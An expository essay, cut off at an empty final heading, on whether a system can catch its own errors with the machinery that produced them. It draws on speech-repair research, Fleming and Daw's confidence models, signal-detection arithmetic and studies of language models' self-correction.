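# Can a system detect its own errors using the same machinery that produced them?

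## What it takes to catch one's own error

Error monitoring is the process by which a person or machine judges whether its own output is wrong. Psychologists have studied it for about a century, mainly in speech, which provides plenty of examples. Speakers revise about one in ten utterances, according to Gauvin and Hartsuiker's *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (2020). More recently, computer scientists have studied error monitoring in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In both fields, the *producer* is the process that generates a word, answer or action, and the *monitor* is the process that judges whether that output is wrong. The two may share some or all of their parts, in which case whatever caused the producer's error may also cause the monitor to miss it.

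In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) analysed 959 spontaneous corrections made by 53 Dutch-speaking adults as they described patterns of coloured dots for a listener to draw. One speaker began "to the ye", stopped before the last consonant of *geel* (Dutch for "yellow"), and continued "to the orange node".

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked a language model for the sum of 1 and 1 and planted the sentence "The answer is 3" in the model's own reply. The model ended its turn without correcting the error, although it corrected the same sentence in a user's message. The model did not make this error itself, since Tsui wrote it, but it could plainly do the sum, just as the speaker could presumably tell orange from yellow. A system can therefore have the knowledge that would expose an error and still not use it at the right moment.

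### How people speak and how models write

Levelt divides speaking into three stages. The speaker first settles on a message, for instance that the path leads to the orange node. The second stage, formulating, puts the message into language. It retrieves a word by its meaning and grammar, retrieves the word's sounds, fits the words into a phrase and produces a string of instructions for the mouth. Levelt equates this string with inner speech, the silent words that people can attend to before they say them. The third stage, articulation, turns the string into sound. On Levelt's view, speakers can inspect the message and the inner or spoken words, but little or nothing of the steps between. Other theories of monitoring dispute this.

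A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a long list of numbers for each token in the text so far and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's list with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it carries information from one layer to the next. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, and the computation runs again with that token added to the text. The model cannot delete a token, so if it writes "3" by mistake, it can only correct the error in later text.

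A chat is also a single string of tokens. Special markers divide it into the user's turns and the assistant's turns, and Tsui's test changed only the position of the false sentence relative to these markers. Models learn what to do with the markers in post-training, the phase after the initial training on large amounts of text, when developers use example conversations and rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Many current models also learn in this phase to write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them correct a mistake in that reasoning before the answer begins.

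### Detecting, locating and correcting

Detecting an error means judging that something is wrong. Locating it means finding which word or step is wrong, and correcting it means putting the right one in its place. People can detect an error without locating or correcting it. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, describes someone who heard a pair of hair scissors called a "hair comb" and afterwards reported a "vague feeling that something was wrong", but had not known what it was. Correction can also fail after detection succeeds. A speaker in the same collection said "Chinee—Japa—Mexican food to go", promptly catching the first wrong word, replacing it with another wrong word, and promptly catching that one too.

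In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested language models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that Google's model PaLM 2 had written on five kinds of task, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first faulty step in each, if there was one. In one example, the model had to sort four words and left out *hypochlorite* at its fourth step. Five models then had to name the first faulty step or state that there was none. The best of them, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked. When the researchers told a model where the error was and let it continue from there, however, performance rose on all five tasks.

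GPT-4 and its 52.87% are long out of date, but the separation holds. GPT-4 had not written the reasoning it was checking, so its misses cannot come from a special blindness to its own work. It had trouble locating errors in anyone's text. Having the correct answer does not necessarily help, either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the first wrong step in students' solutions even when given the reference solution. Anyone who wants to show that a monitor fails *because* it shares parts with the producer first has to rule out this general difficulty in locating errors.

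### Slips and mistakes

A *slip* is an output that departs from what the system intended or would normally produce. A *mistake* follows faithfully from a false belief or a faulty method. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives medical cases. A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip; one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, however carefully they do the arithmetic. (Reason adds lapses, such as a dose that a nurse gives late. They are failures of execution, and here they count with the slips.)

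The distinction between slips and mistakes matters because a monitor needs something to compare the output with. The physician meant to write 0.5 but wrote 5, so comparing the output with the intention reveals the slip. The same comparison can't reveal a mistake, because the output matches an intention that is itself wrong. Norman explicitly concludes that the monitor in his own model of action, which compares acts with intentions, cannot notice a wrongly specified intention.

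Even a slip can go unnoticed if the comparison happens at the wrong level. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and kept repeating it through several rounds of confusion. In his interpretation, the wrong word had already become the target before any check took place, so checking could only confirm that "window" was pronounced correctly. Norman concludes that a complex act needs separate checks at many levels, from meaning down to movement.

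Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, calls mistakes "much harder to detect than slips". The clearest figures supporting this come from a 1984 experiment by Allwood, as reported in Alexander's *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (1998). Sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems, and they caught 87% of their errors of execution but only 52% of their errors of method. Other evidence that Alexander reviews is mixed. In a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues, people working with a database missed similar shares of both kinds of error in one set of tasks: 16% of slips and lapses, and 14% to 18% of mistakes. In another set, they missed 5% of slips and lapses, 6% of mistakes that came from misapplying a familiar rule, and 32% of mistakes that came from reasoning about something unfamiliar. Mistakes of this last kind seem to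 be the ones that are harder to detect, though not always.

Alexander's own data, 245 incident reports from airline pilots, show no significant difference between slips and mistakes in who caught them. Air traffic control caught more than half of each. This is weak evidence against Reason, though, because pilots tend to report what has gone visibly wrong. A pilot who dials in 3,000 feet instead of 8,000 and fixes it a second later is unlikely to report it.

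An observer can't always tell a slip from a mistake. Levelt concedes that a speaker who replaces one colour word with another may have misperceived the dot, in which case the error was a mistake and the repair was a change of mind. With a language model, one can at least ask the same question again. A model that has learned a false date will tend to repeat it, so if it gives a wrong date once and the right date on the next nine tries, the wrong one was a slip.

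### What producer and monitor can share

"The same machinery" could refer to several things, and they come apart.

One requirement is knowledge, which a language model stores mostly in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model writes. Levelt notes that speaking and understanding draw on a common store of words. Someone who believes that "prodigal" means "long absent" will use it that way and not notice the mistake when they hear it. A second copy of a language model, started with no earlier text, has the same false beliefs as the first.

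The producer and the monitor can also rely on the same evidence. *Reducing number entry errors* contrasts a person who hits the wrong key while entering expenses with one who has picked up the wrong receipt. Checking the entry against the receipt reveals the first error but not the second. Even a colleague who thinks very differently would miss the second error if they checked against the same receipt.

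A monitor can also use the producer's intermediate states, the partial results on the way to an output. In the word-sorting example, the fourth step lists three words in the right order and omits only *hypochlorite*, which the model put back in its final answer. A monitor that starts from the fourth step inherits the omission and would have to go back to the original list to find it. The same issue arises at a finer grain in a language model's residual stream, where a monitor that reads the producer's internal numbers picks up any errors already in them, along with any signs of uncertainty.

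Last, the two can share a particular run or conversation. A model that reviews its answer a few lines later has the same weights and the whole history of how it reached that answer, including its earlier commitment to it. The same model in a *fresh context*, a new conversation that contains the work but not that history, shares only the weights. Tsui's planted sum shows that the conversation can affect whether a model catches an error even when the model certainly has the knowledge to catch it.

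A check can share knowledge, evidence or intermediate steps with the process it checks, and it can share some of these without the others. Two different models that read the same faulty document share evidence but not weights. A person who redoes a calculation on clean paper the next morning uses the same knowledge and evidence but none of the earlier intermediate steps. So we can't tell which errors a check could have caught just from knowing that a system checked itself.

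### Scoring a monitor

Two rates describe a monitor that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The *hit rate* is the share of errors it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much without the other. In most of Tyen and colleagues' tasks, 85% of the sampled outputs ended in a wrong answer. A rule that flagged every output would therefore have had a perfect hit rate and been right 85% of the time, without distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones.

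If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, a monitor with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Removing these leaves 80 answers, 72 of them right, which raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the monitor instead flags 60% of both kinds, it removes the same 12 wrong answers but also 48 right ones. Of the 40 that remain, 32 are right, so accuracy is still 80%.

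Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If a monitor has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, discarding the answers it flags multiplies those odds by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*). For the useful monitor, this factor is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the odds to 9 to 1. For the useless one, it is 0.4/0.4, or 1, so the odds stay the same. Discarding flagged answers improves the odds only when the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate, however high the hit rate is.

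If the system revises flagged answers instead of discarding them, a poor monitor makes the results worse. Suppose revision repairs half of the wrong answers it is given and spoils half of the right ones. With the useful monitor, revision repairs 6 answers and spoils 4, raising the number of right answers from 80 to 82. With the useless one, it also repairs 6 but spoils 24, so the number falls to 62.

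A monitor that checks more often also raises more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues found that accuracy on faultless reasoning dropped considerably when they replaced a single verdict on the whole piece with a written-out check of every step. They suspect that each extra check is another chance to find fault. For example, if a check wrongly flags one correct step in twenty, independently each time, it will raise at least one false alarm on 46% of faultless twelve-step pieces.

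Many monitors output a degree of confidence rather than a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold below which an answer is flagged. A higher threshold catches more errors (hits) but also flags more correct answers (false alarms). AUROC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds, measures the monitor's performance independently of that choice. It equals the probability that the monitor gives a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers get confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones get 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer ranks higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold or account for how common errors are.

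Recordings of everyday speech can give a minimum hit rate, but not a false-alarm rate. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite a reanalysis of a classic collection of slips in which speakers corrected 70–80% of their sound errors and 50–63% of their word errors. The true hit rates may be higher, since speakers may notice an error without correcting it. False alarms are harder to identify. A quarter of the repairs in Levelt's recordings changed nothing, as when someone says "go to a red, red node". Such a repair may have been a false alarm, or the monitor may have caught a wrong word before it was spoken, and the recording is the same in both cases.

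## Why a second look needs some evidence of its own

Hit rates and false-alarm rates measure how well a monitor works, but they don't explain why one monitor works better than another. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) looks for the explanation in the monitor's evidence. It compares three mathematical models of someone who makes a simple choice and then judges how likely it is to be right. The models differ only in the evidence behind that judgment, and this difference determines whether the person can ever conclude that the choice was wrong.

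In all three models, the person has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The true direction, *d*, is −1 for left and 1 for right, and both are equally likely. The producer receives only a sample, a number drawn from a bell curve centred on *d*, which represents the visual system's estimate of the drift. It chooses "right" if the sample is positive and "left" if it is negative. In the examples below, the noise in each sample has variance 1, so the sample has the correct sign, and the producer chooses correctly, about 84% of the time. The monitor's *confidence* is the probability, given its evidence, that the choice matches *d*.

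### One sample for both jobs

In the first-order model, the monitor uses the same sample that determined the choice. For a sample *x*, the odds of rightward against leftward motion are $e^{2x}$ to 1, the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at *x*. A sample of +0.3 gives odds of 1.8 to 1, so the producer chooses "right" and the monitor's confidence is about 0.65. A sample of −2 gives odds of 55 to 1 for leftward motion, so the choice is "left" and the confidence is 0.98.

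Confidence in "right" could fall below 0.5 only if the sample were negative, favouring leftward motion, but then the producer would have chosen "left". Confidence in the chosen answer therefore never falls below 0.5. With four possible answers the minimum would drop to 0.25, but no other answer could look more probable than the chosen one, so a first-order system can doubt its choice but can't conclude that it was wrong.

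First-order confidence is still informative. In this example, it separates right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80. The person could use it to decide when to ask for help or look again, but never to switch to the other answer.

A first-order system can even appear to detect errors. As the motion gets clearer, people's confidence typically rises when they are right and falls when they are wrong. The fall need not mean that they have noticed the error. When the motion is clear, a sample on the wrong side of zero is usually close to zero, so a first-order system also has low confidence in its errors. Fleming and Daw show that all three models produce this pattern.

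The limit of 0.5 holds only if the choice follows the sample. Suppose the sample favours "right" but the person accidentally presses the key for "left". A monitor with both the sample and the keypress can give "left" a confidence below 0.5. The monitor can therefore use first-order evidence to detect a slip in carrying out the choice, but not an error already in the sample.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes the token to which it gives the highest probability. A monitor with only those probabilities could flag the token as doubtful but could never identify a better one. This is strictly true only of single tokens, because taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable whole answer. The argument also fails when the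 model samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. It then sometimes writes an unlikely token, and a monitor could use the same probabilities to identify a more likely one.

### Evidence that arrives after the choice

In the post-decisional model, the monitor has both the producer's sample and a later one. Suppose the producer chose "right" on a sample of +0.3, and the later sample is −1.2. The early sample favours rightward motion by 1.8 to 1, and the later one favours leftward motion by 11 to 1. Together they favour leftward motion by about 6 to 1, so confidence in "right" falls to about 0.14, and the monitor can now flag the choice as wrong.

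The brain may get the later sample without another look at the dots, by continuing to process what the eyes took in before the response. Experimenters can also supply one, as Fleming, van der Putten and Daw did in *Neural mediators of changes of mind about perceptual decisions*. They showed people more motion after they had judged its direction. The new motion either supported or contradicted that judgment, and the researchers rewarded people for confidence that matched whether they had judged correctly.

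The post-decisional model assumes the monitor has all the evidence the producer had. That would be true if the brain kept adding evidence to a perfect running total. If the total fades, or the monitor gets only a noisy copy of it, the monitor lacks some of the producer's evidence.

### Two samples that share some of their noise

The second-order model covers those cases. Fleming and Daw introduce it with two people watching the same dots. One presses a key, and the other sees which key it was and judges how likely it is to be correct. The second person has their own view of the dots but no access to what the first person saw. Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own choices in the same way, as if someone else had made them.

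The producer's sample has noise of size σ_act and the monitor's sample has noise of size σ_conf. Both samples centre on *d*, and a covariance matrix describes their noise:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_{act}^2 & \rho\,\sigma_{act}\,\sigma_{conf} \\ \rho\,\sigma_{act}\,\sigma_{conf} & \sigma_{conf}^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries on the diagonal give the variance of each sample. The other two contain the correlation ρ, which measures how strongly the errors in the two samples are related. A flicker on the screen that misleads both people raises ρ, while a blink by one of them lowers it because it affects only one sample. When ρ is 1 and the noise is equal, the two samples are the same number, and the model reduces to the first-order model.

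The effect of ρ is easiest to see with a crude monitor that rejects a choice whenever its own sample points to the opposite choice. The results below assume a noise variance of 1 for both samples.

| Correlation ρ | Errors it rejects | Right choices it rejects | Accuracy of the choices it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 5% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 84% |

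In every row, the monitor's sample taken alone points the right way 84% of the time. The monitor gets worse as the correlation rises only because its sample is wrong more often when the producer's is wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, whatever pushed the producer's sample to the wrong side of zero has usually pushed the monitor's there too.

A monitor that underestimates the correlation will also be overconfident. Suppose the producer chooses "right" and the monitor's sample is +1. If the monitor treats the two samples as independent when their correlation is actually 0.9, it will be 98% confident in a choice that is correct only 88% of the time. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, slightly wrong beliefs about the noise or the correlation produced various patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence.

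### Why one's own choice is evidence

The crude monitor doesn't use the producer's choice, which is available to it even though the producer's sample is not. That choice is useful evidence because the producer is correct 84% of the time. When the samples are independent, a choice of "right" favours rightward motion by 5.3 to 1. If the monitor's own sample is −1.2, which favours leftward motion by 11 to 1, the combined odds are only about 2 to 1 against the choice, and confidence in it is 0.32.

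The post-decisional monitor reached 0.14 with the same two samples. It had access to the producer's sample, which was only +0.3, so it gave the choice little weight. The second-order monitor received only the producer's choice, "right", and had to assume that the choice was as reliable as usual.

If the monitor's own sample is exactly 0, only the choice can inform its confidence. That confidence is 0.84 when the samples are independent and about 0.7 when their correlation is 0.6. At a correlation of 1 it is 0.5, because the choice adds nothing to the information in the monitor's own sample.

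With independent samples, an ideal monitor therefore rejects a choice only if its own sample lies more than 0.83 on the other side of zero. It catches 57% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of right choices. The crude monitor catches 84% of errors but wrongly rejects 16% of right choices. Because right choices are much more common than errors, the ideal monitor judges about 90% of all choices correctly, and the crude one about 84%.

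Fleming and Daw point out that people may be in this position whenever they forget their reasons. Someone who remembers what they decided but not why can reasonably treat the decision as evidence of their reasons.

### Judging better or worse than one chooses

The monitor's evidence can be better or worse than the producer's, so people's self-evaluation needn't be as good as their choices. Psychologists compare the two with a ratio, meta-d′/d′. The denominator, d′, measures how well the producer distinguishes left from right. It is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves divided by the size of the noise, which is 2 in the running example. The numerator, meta-d′, is the d′ that a first-order system would need for its confidence to separate correct choices from incorrect ones as well as the person's does. If people rated their confidence using exactly the evidence behind their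 choices, we would expect a ratio of 1.

In the second-order model, the ratio falls when the monitor's sample is noisier or when the samples are more correlated. It rises above 1 when the monitor's sample is sufficiently accurate and independent. Maniscalco and Lau, who devised the measure, suggested that such high ratios might be artefacts of estimation, but Fleming and Daw reply that they routinely see these ratios in real participants. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, ratios above 1 occurred alongside confidence below 0.5, so a person whose self-evaluation is better than their choices is probably detecting some errors outright.

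Noise and extra evidence can also occur together. *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* estimates them separately for low-level judgments about simple image features and for higher-level judgments. In its first experiment, people rated their high-level judgments more efficiently than their low-level ones, even though the high-level ratings contained more noise. The low-level ratings showed little sign of extra evidence.

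Some people with damage to the visual cortex can tell stimuli apart well above chance but have little idea which of their answers are right, a condition known as blindsight. At the opposite extreme, called "blind insight", people choose at about chance level but their confidence still distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. A first-order model has trouble explaining either, because it gives the producer and the monitor the same information.

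### Does making the choice change the judgment?

Unlike the other two, the second-order model predicts that people will judge a choice more accurately after making it than before, because the choice itself is informative. It also predicts slightly lower average confidence after the choice, since people can now disagree with what they did.

While revising their paper, Fleming and Daw came across a 2016 experiment by Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń that had already tested this. Participants saw a word and decided whether it was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Some rated their confidence before deciding and others afterwards. Those who decided first were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their average confidence was also lower, but not significantly so.

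Waiting until after the decision also gives people more time to think, and this extra thinking could explain the result. Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020), in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, tried to remove this advantage. Their participants judged whether most of the moving dots on a screen were red or green, and a cue on each trial showed which key stood for which colour. Participants rated their confidence before the cue, between the cue and the keypress, or after the keypress. A one-second blank after the dots was meant to give them time to finish processing what they had seen.

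The 15 participants' confidence ratings were more efficient after the keypress than before the cue. Efficiency here means how well confidence separates right choices from wrong ones, minus how well the person chooses. Neither component changed significantly on its own, and the middle condition didn't differ significantly from the other two. In a second experiment, with 19 people and a fixed assignment of keys, rating after the keypress again had a small advantage. The combined data were 19 times as likely if acting helps as if it doesn't.

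Wokke and colleagues argue that extra time can't explain this, because it would also have made the choices more accurate, and they weren't. But evidence that arrives after a keypress can improve the confidence rating without improving the choice, as the post-decisional model predicts. The blank makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, instead removed the response from some trials. Their 23 participants watched a pattern drift alternately left and right for five seconds and decided which direction had lasted longer in total. They answered with a keypress on some trials, while on others they were supposed to decide silently and go straight to the confidence rating. The researchers had registered their prediction that the keypress would improve people's self-evaluation,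 but it had no detectable effect on self-evaluation or average confidence.

This is weaker evidence against a role for action than it may seem. To score the silent decisions, the researchers had to guess them from keys that participants held down to track the motion. On trials where they could check, the guess matched the person's answer only about 65% of the time. Their estimate of the effect on meta-d′/d′ was imprecise enough to be compatible with a large effect in either direction, although their simulations suggested that poor guesses could explain only part of the null result. More fundamentally, a person who has silently settled on "left" already knows their choice, and the second-order model requires the choice but no physical movement.

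"Action informs confidence" can therefore mean that the choice itself is evidence, as in Fleming and Daw's equations, or that people draw on signals from the movement, such as how quickly or easily they responded. Filevich and colleagues, like others before them, found that people were much more confident after fast responses. They doubt that response speed was the cause, because removing the response didn't change average confidence.

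Other experiments suggest that movement affects confidence, though not always helpfully. Fleming and Daw describe work in which researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Stimulation that matched a person's response raised their confidence, while stimulation that conflicted with it lowered their confidence in correct choices without changing their accuracy. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* cites a similar finding by Sanchez and colleagues that people became more confident, but no more accurate, when responding took more effort. In these cases, signals from the movement changed people's confidence without giving them any information about the dots.

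People also vary in whether they use such signals. In *Feeling lucky?*, participants reached for a target without seeing where their hand ended up, then rated their confidence. All of them could sense their hand's position when asked about it, but only about a third used that sense in their ratings.

### The case for simpler models

A good deal of evidence supports simpler models. Fleming and Daw report that Maniscalco and Lau compared several models of confidence ratings and got the best fit from one in which the monitor receives a noisy copy of the producer's evidence. Models with two separate streams of evidence fit worse. The model comparison in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* also favoured a model in which choice and confidence use the same noisy evidence, although confidence has some additional noise and its evidence can keep accumulating after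 the choice.

Fleming and Daw can accommodate these results, because a noisy copy is a monitor's sample with a high correlation and more noise. Models with separate streams correspond to a low correlation. Fleming and Daw see this breadth as a strength, but it also means few patterns of confidence could count against the second-order model as a whole. They claim only that the model fits some of the data, not that people always judge themselves in a second-order way.

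People sometimes detect an error so soon after making it that little further evidence seems to have had time to accumulate. This suggests that evidence against the response was already building up in a separate, parallel stream.

The effects of choosing have rival explanations too. In an experiment by Kvam and colleagues, people either judged the direction of moving dots or made an arbitrary mouse click, and then rated their confidence. Their ratings were less extreme and more accurate after a judgment than after a click. The second-order model predicts greater accuracy, but Kvam and colleagues argued that the result arose because choosing interfered with how people took in the evidence that followed.

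Models also differ on whether shared noise is bad for a monitor. An older model of confidence in memory, the stochastic detection and retrieval model, also has one sample for the answer and one for the confidence rating, but it predicts that a higher correlation between them makes confidence more accurate, because confidence then follows performance more closely. The predictions differ because people in the memory model rate their confidence by comparing the sample with fixed cut-offs, whereas in Fleming and Daw's model they work out the probability that they were right. In Fleming and Daw's model, a sample that always agrees with the producer's can never reveal an error. Fleming and Daw propose testing the two predictions against each other.

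### What an ideal observer leaves open

Fleming and Daw's monitor is an ideal observer, meaning that it makes the best possible judgment from the evidence it has. The model shows what information a monitor needs to catch an error, but not what supplies that information in a real brain or machine. The monitor's sample could come from a separate pathway, from later activity in the same neurons, from a noisy copy of the producer's evidence, or from competition between responses that continues after a keypress. In a language model, it could come from reading over the finished answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to recognising that a name is wrong without being able to recall the right one.

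The model also doesn't require a monitor to represent its own thinking. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) point out in *Metacognition* that a judgment about one's own decision may rest entirely on information about the stimulus. For example, someone may doubt their answer because the dots they saw were faint, without representing anything about how they decided.

All of these arrangements could produce the same noise and the same correlation, in which case they would catch the same errors. Researchers can't distinguish them using hit rates and confidence ratings alone. To find out which one a person or a language model uses, they have to measure the suspected mechanism directly or interfere with it.

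## Listening to one's own speech

The best-known account of speech monitoring is that speakers get evidence of their errors by listening to themselves. In 1983, Levelt proposed that people check their own words with the system they use to understand other people's. He called this a perceptual loop because the output of the production system returns through comprehension. The idea is much older. Levelt quotes the neurologist Carl Wernicke, who in 1874 attributed some of his patients' speech problems to the loss of an unconscious correction by the "sound image".

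Researchers have since drowned out speakers' voices with noise, replaced the words they heard through headphones, and studied people whose strokes impaired their comprehension or their ability to notice their own errors. The results are good evidence that some check happens before speakers hear themselves, but it is much less clear that this check uses comprehension.

### The inner and outer loops

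Suppose a speaker means "orange" but retrieves the word "yellow". In the outer loop, she says "yellow", hears it, and understands it as she would another person's speech. The inner loop starts earlier, once formulation has produced the string of instructions for the mouth. The comprehension system takes in that string directly, recognises "yellow" and works out its meaning. In both loops, the monitor then compares the meaning YELLOW with the intended message, ORANGE, which is still in working memory. The monitor signals the mismatch, and the speaker stops.

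The monitor also checks speech against standards that don't depend on the message, such as grammar, loudness and whether a string of sounds is a word. One of Levelt's speakers said "eenheed" instead of *eenheid*, the Dutch for "unit". Any Dutch listener could tell that this was wrong without knowing what the speaker meant. Speakers correct more of their sound errors than their word errors, perhaps because a sound error often produces a non-word, whereas a wrong word such as "yellow" is an error only if the speaker meant something else.

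The loop reuses nearly everything a listener uses to understand speech, including the store of words. The monitor has no access to the steps by which the producer chose a word, so it has to work out the meaning again from the finished string. In Fleming and Daw's terms, this gives the monitor a sample of its own. Random noise in word retrieval might cause "yellow" to be selected, but it doesn't affect what "yellow" means to a listener. The monitor would still miss a false belief about a word's meaning, as with "prodigal".

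Levelt had two reasons to prefer this arrangement to a monitor inside the production system. People can already spot errors of sound, grammar and meaning in other people's speech, so a second set of detectors seemed wasteful. He also thought speakers have no access to the intermediate steps of formulation, though he admitted the evidence was incomplete.

The last step in the loop is to halt. Levelt's "main interruption rule" is that speakers stop as soon as they detect trouble, wherever they are in the sentence. One speaker broke off in the middle of "node", which was correct, because he had said "straight on" instead of "right" a few syllables earlier. When speakers continued past an error, they stopped at the end of a phrase 66% of the time, compared with 58% at matching points in their other utterances. Levelt concluded that people notice more trouble towards the ends of phrases, rather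 than delaying their stop to finish the phrase, because speakers who stopped immediately after the wrong word were at the end of a phrase even more often, 74% of the time.

Later work has weakened the rule. Nooteboom and Quené, in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, elicited errors with tongue twisters and found that speakers often had a repair ready the moment they stopped. They infer that speakers sometimes detect an error but keep talking until they have a repair. The time between an error and the interruption is therefore an upper limit on how long detection took.

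### Too fast for the ears

Some interruptions come so soon after the error that the speaker can't have heard it. One speaker said only "v-" before switching from "vertical" to "horizontal". Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite estimates that hearing a word, recognising it and stopping takes 350 to 400 milliseconds. In a 2017 experiment, Nooteboom and Quené measured how long speakers took to interrupt themselves. They used a standard method for inducing slips, in which participants see several word pairs whose first consonants come in one order, then have to say a pair with the order reversed. Sometimes "good beer" comes out as "bood geer". The times from error to interruption formed two clusters about 500 milliseconds apart, the earlier one peaking at around 140 milliseconds. The obvious interpretation is that the inner loop produces the early cluster and the outer loop the late one.

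Hartsuiker and Kolk (2001), in *Error Monitoring in Speech Production*, turned Levelt's theory into a computer model to test whether comprehension could work fast enough. For a word that the speaker hears, the model allows 50 milliseconds for hearing, 100 for parsing, 50 for comparing the result with the target and 150 for stopping, a total of 350. The inner loop skips the hearing stage and starts while the mouth is still getting ready, so it stops speech about 200 milliseconds after the error begins on average, and random variation makes some interruptions much faster. The model reproduced the intervals measured in people when it used both loops, but the intervals became much too long when Hartsuiker and Kolk disabled the inner loop.

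The simulation shows that a check through comprehension would be fast enough, but any other check that took 150 milliseconds would fit just as well. Nooteboom and Quené therefore advise caution about the stages that Hartsuiker and Kolk assigned to comprehension. They also note that the 500-millisecond gap between the clusters is much longer than the model predicts.

Other evidence also shows that something evaluates words before the mouth produces them, but it doesn't show that comprehension does this. People who recite a tongue twister silently report slips in it, so they can inspect unspoken words. In the experiment with swapped consonants, people make fewer slips when the swap would produce an obscenity. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (Roelofs, 2020) points out that their skin still shows signs of emotional arousal on those trials, which suggests that they formed the obscene phrase and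 suppressed it.

Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt looked for a more specific sign of comprehension. Listeners usually recognise a word at its uniqueness point, the sound at which it diverges from every other word in the language. Participants saw a picture and, without saying its name, pressed a button if the name contained a certain sound. Their speed depended on how far the sound was from the uniqueness point, as it would if they were listening to an inner voice. Gauvin and Hartsuiker reply that any process that goes through a word in order and can predict what comes next might show this effect.

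The participants were also silent, whereas someone speaking aloud has to deal with two versions of each word, one planned and one heard a moment later. Wheeldon and Levelt had people search for a sound in the silent translation of a word while counting aloud. They could do it, but took 62 milliseconds longer on average to find the first sound. Roelofs takes this as proof that people can listen inwardly while speaking. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor*, stresses the delay, because counting from one is about the easiest speech there is.

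Huettig and Hartsuiker used eye movements to test whether speakers comprehend their inner speech as they do heard speech. People who hear "beaker" tend to look at the printed word "beaver", because the two sound alike. If inner speech works the same way, speakers should look at the similar-sounding word before they start to speak, but they did so only afterwards. Roelofs objects that people naming pictures look elsewhere before speaking only when the task requires it. The finding counts against the inner loop only if inner speech directs eye movements as heard speech does.

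### Drowning out the voice

Loud noise in headphones blocks the outer loop but not the inner one. Lackner and Tuller compared two kinds of sound error with and without such noise. In an error of place, the speaker puts the tongue or lips in the wrong position, as when saying "d" for "g". In an error of voicing, the speaker gets the vibration of the vocal cords wrong, as when saying "d" for "t".

| Error | Detected with normal hearing | Detected under noise |
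|---|---|---|
| Place of articulation | 92% | 84% |
| Voicing | 72% | 19% |

Speakers who couldn't hear themselves over noise still caught most errors in place of articulation, so hearing oneself isn't necessary for catching these. When they detected an error, they also did so faster than without the noise. Levelt (1992), in *The Perceptual Loop Theory Not Disconfirmed*, explains that noise leaves only the inner loop, which is shorter. He was answering the psychologist Donald MacKay, who suggested that speakers under noise might settle for quicker, less careful judgments.

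Levelt attributes the sharp drop in voicing detection to acoustics. The difference between "d" and "t" (voicing) is larger in sound than the difference between "d" and "g" (place), so speakers lose more when they can't hear it. He argues that this would explain the drop even if the two differences were equally large in inner speech. But if they were, speakers under noise should have caught both kinds of error about equally often, and they caught 84% of place errors and 19% of voicing errors. The theory works only if inner speech represents place much more clearly than voicing. Levelt mentions that this may be so but gives no evidence.

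Speakers may instead detect errors by feeling where their tongue is. An experiment by Postma and Noordanus casts some doubt on this. Participants reported about as many errors when they said the words in their heads as when they mouthed them or spoke under noise, so movement added little. They reported more when they could hear themselves. However, the experiment counted only reported errors, and nobody can know how many errors people make in silence, so the share they detected is unknown.

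Nooteboom and Quené's 2017 experiment is harder to explain with the outer loop. They played loud noise during some trials and found that speakers caught just as many errors late with the noise as without it. If the late cluster came from hearing, noise should have removed it. They suggest that speakers detect these errors through sensations in the mouth. Lackner and Tuller's results might explain part of the discrepancy. They found that noise hardly affected the detection of place errors, and the swapped consonants in "bood geer", for example, differ in place.

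### Saying one word and hearing another

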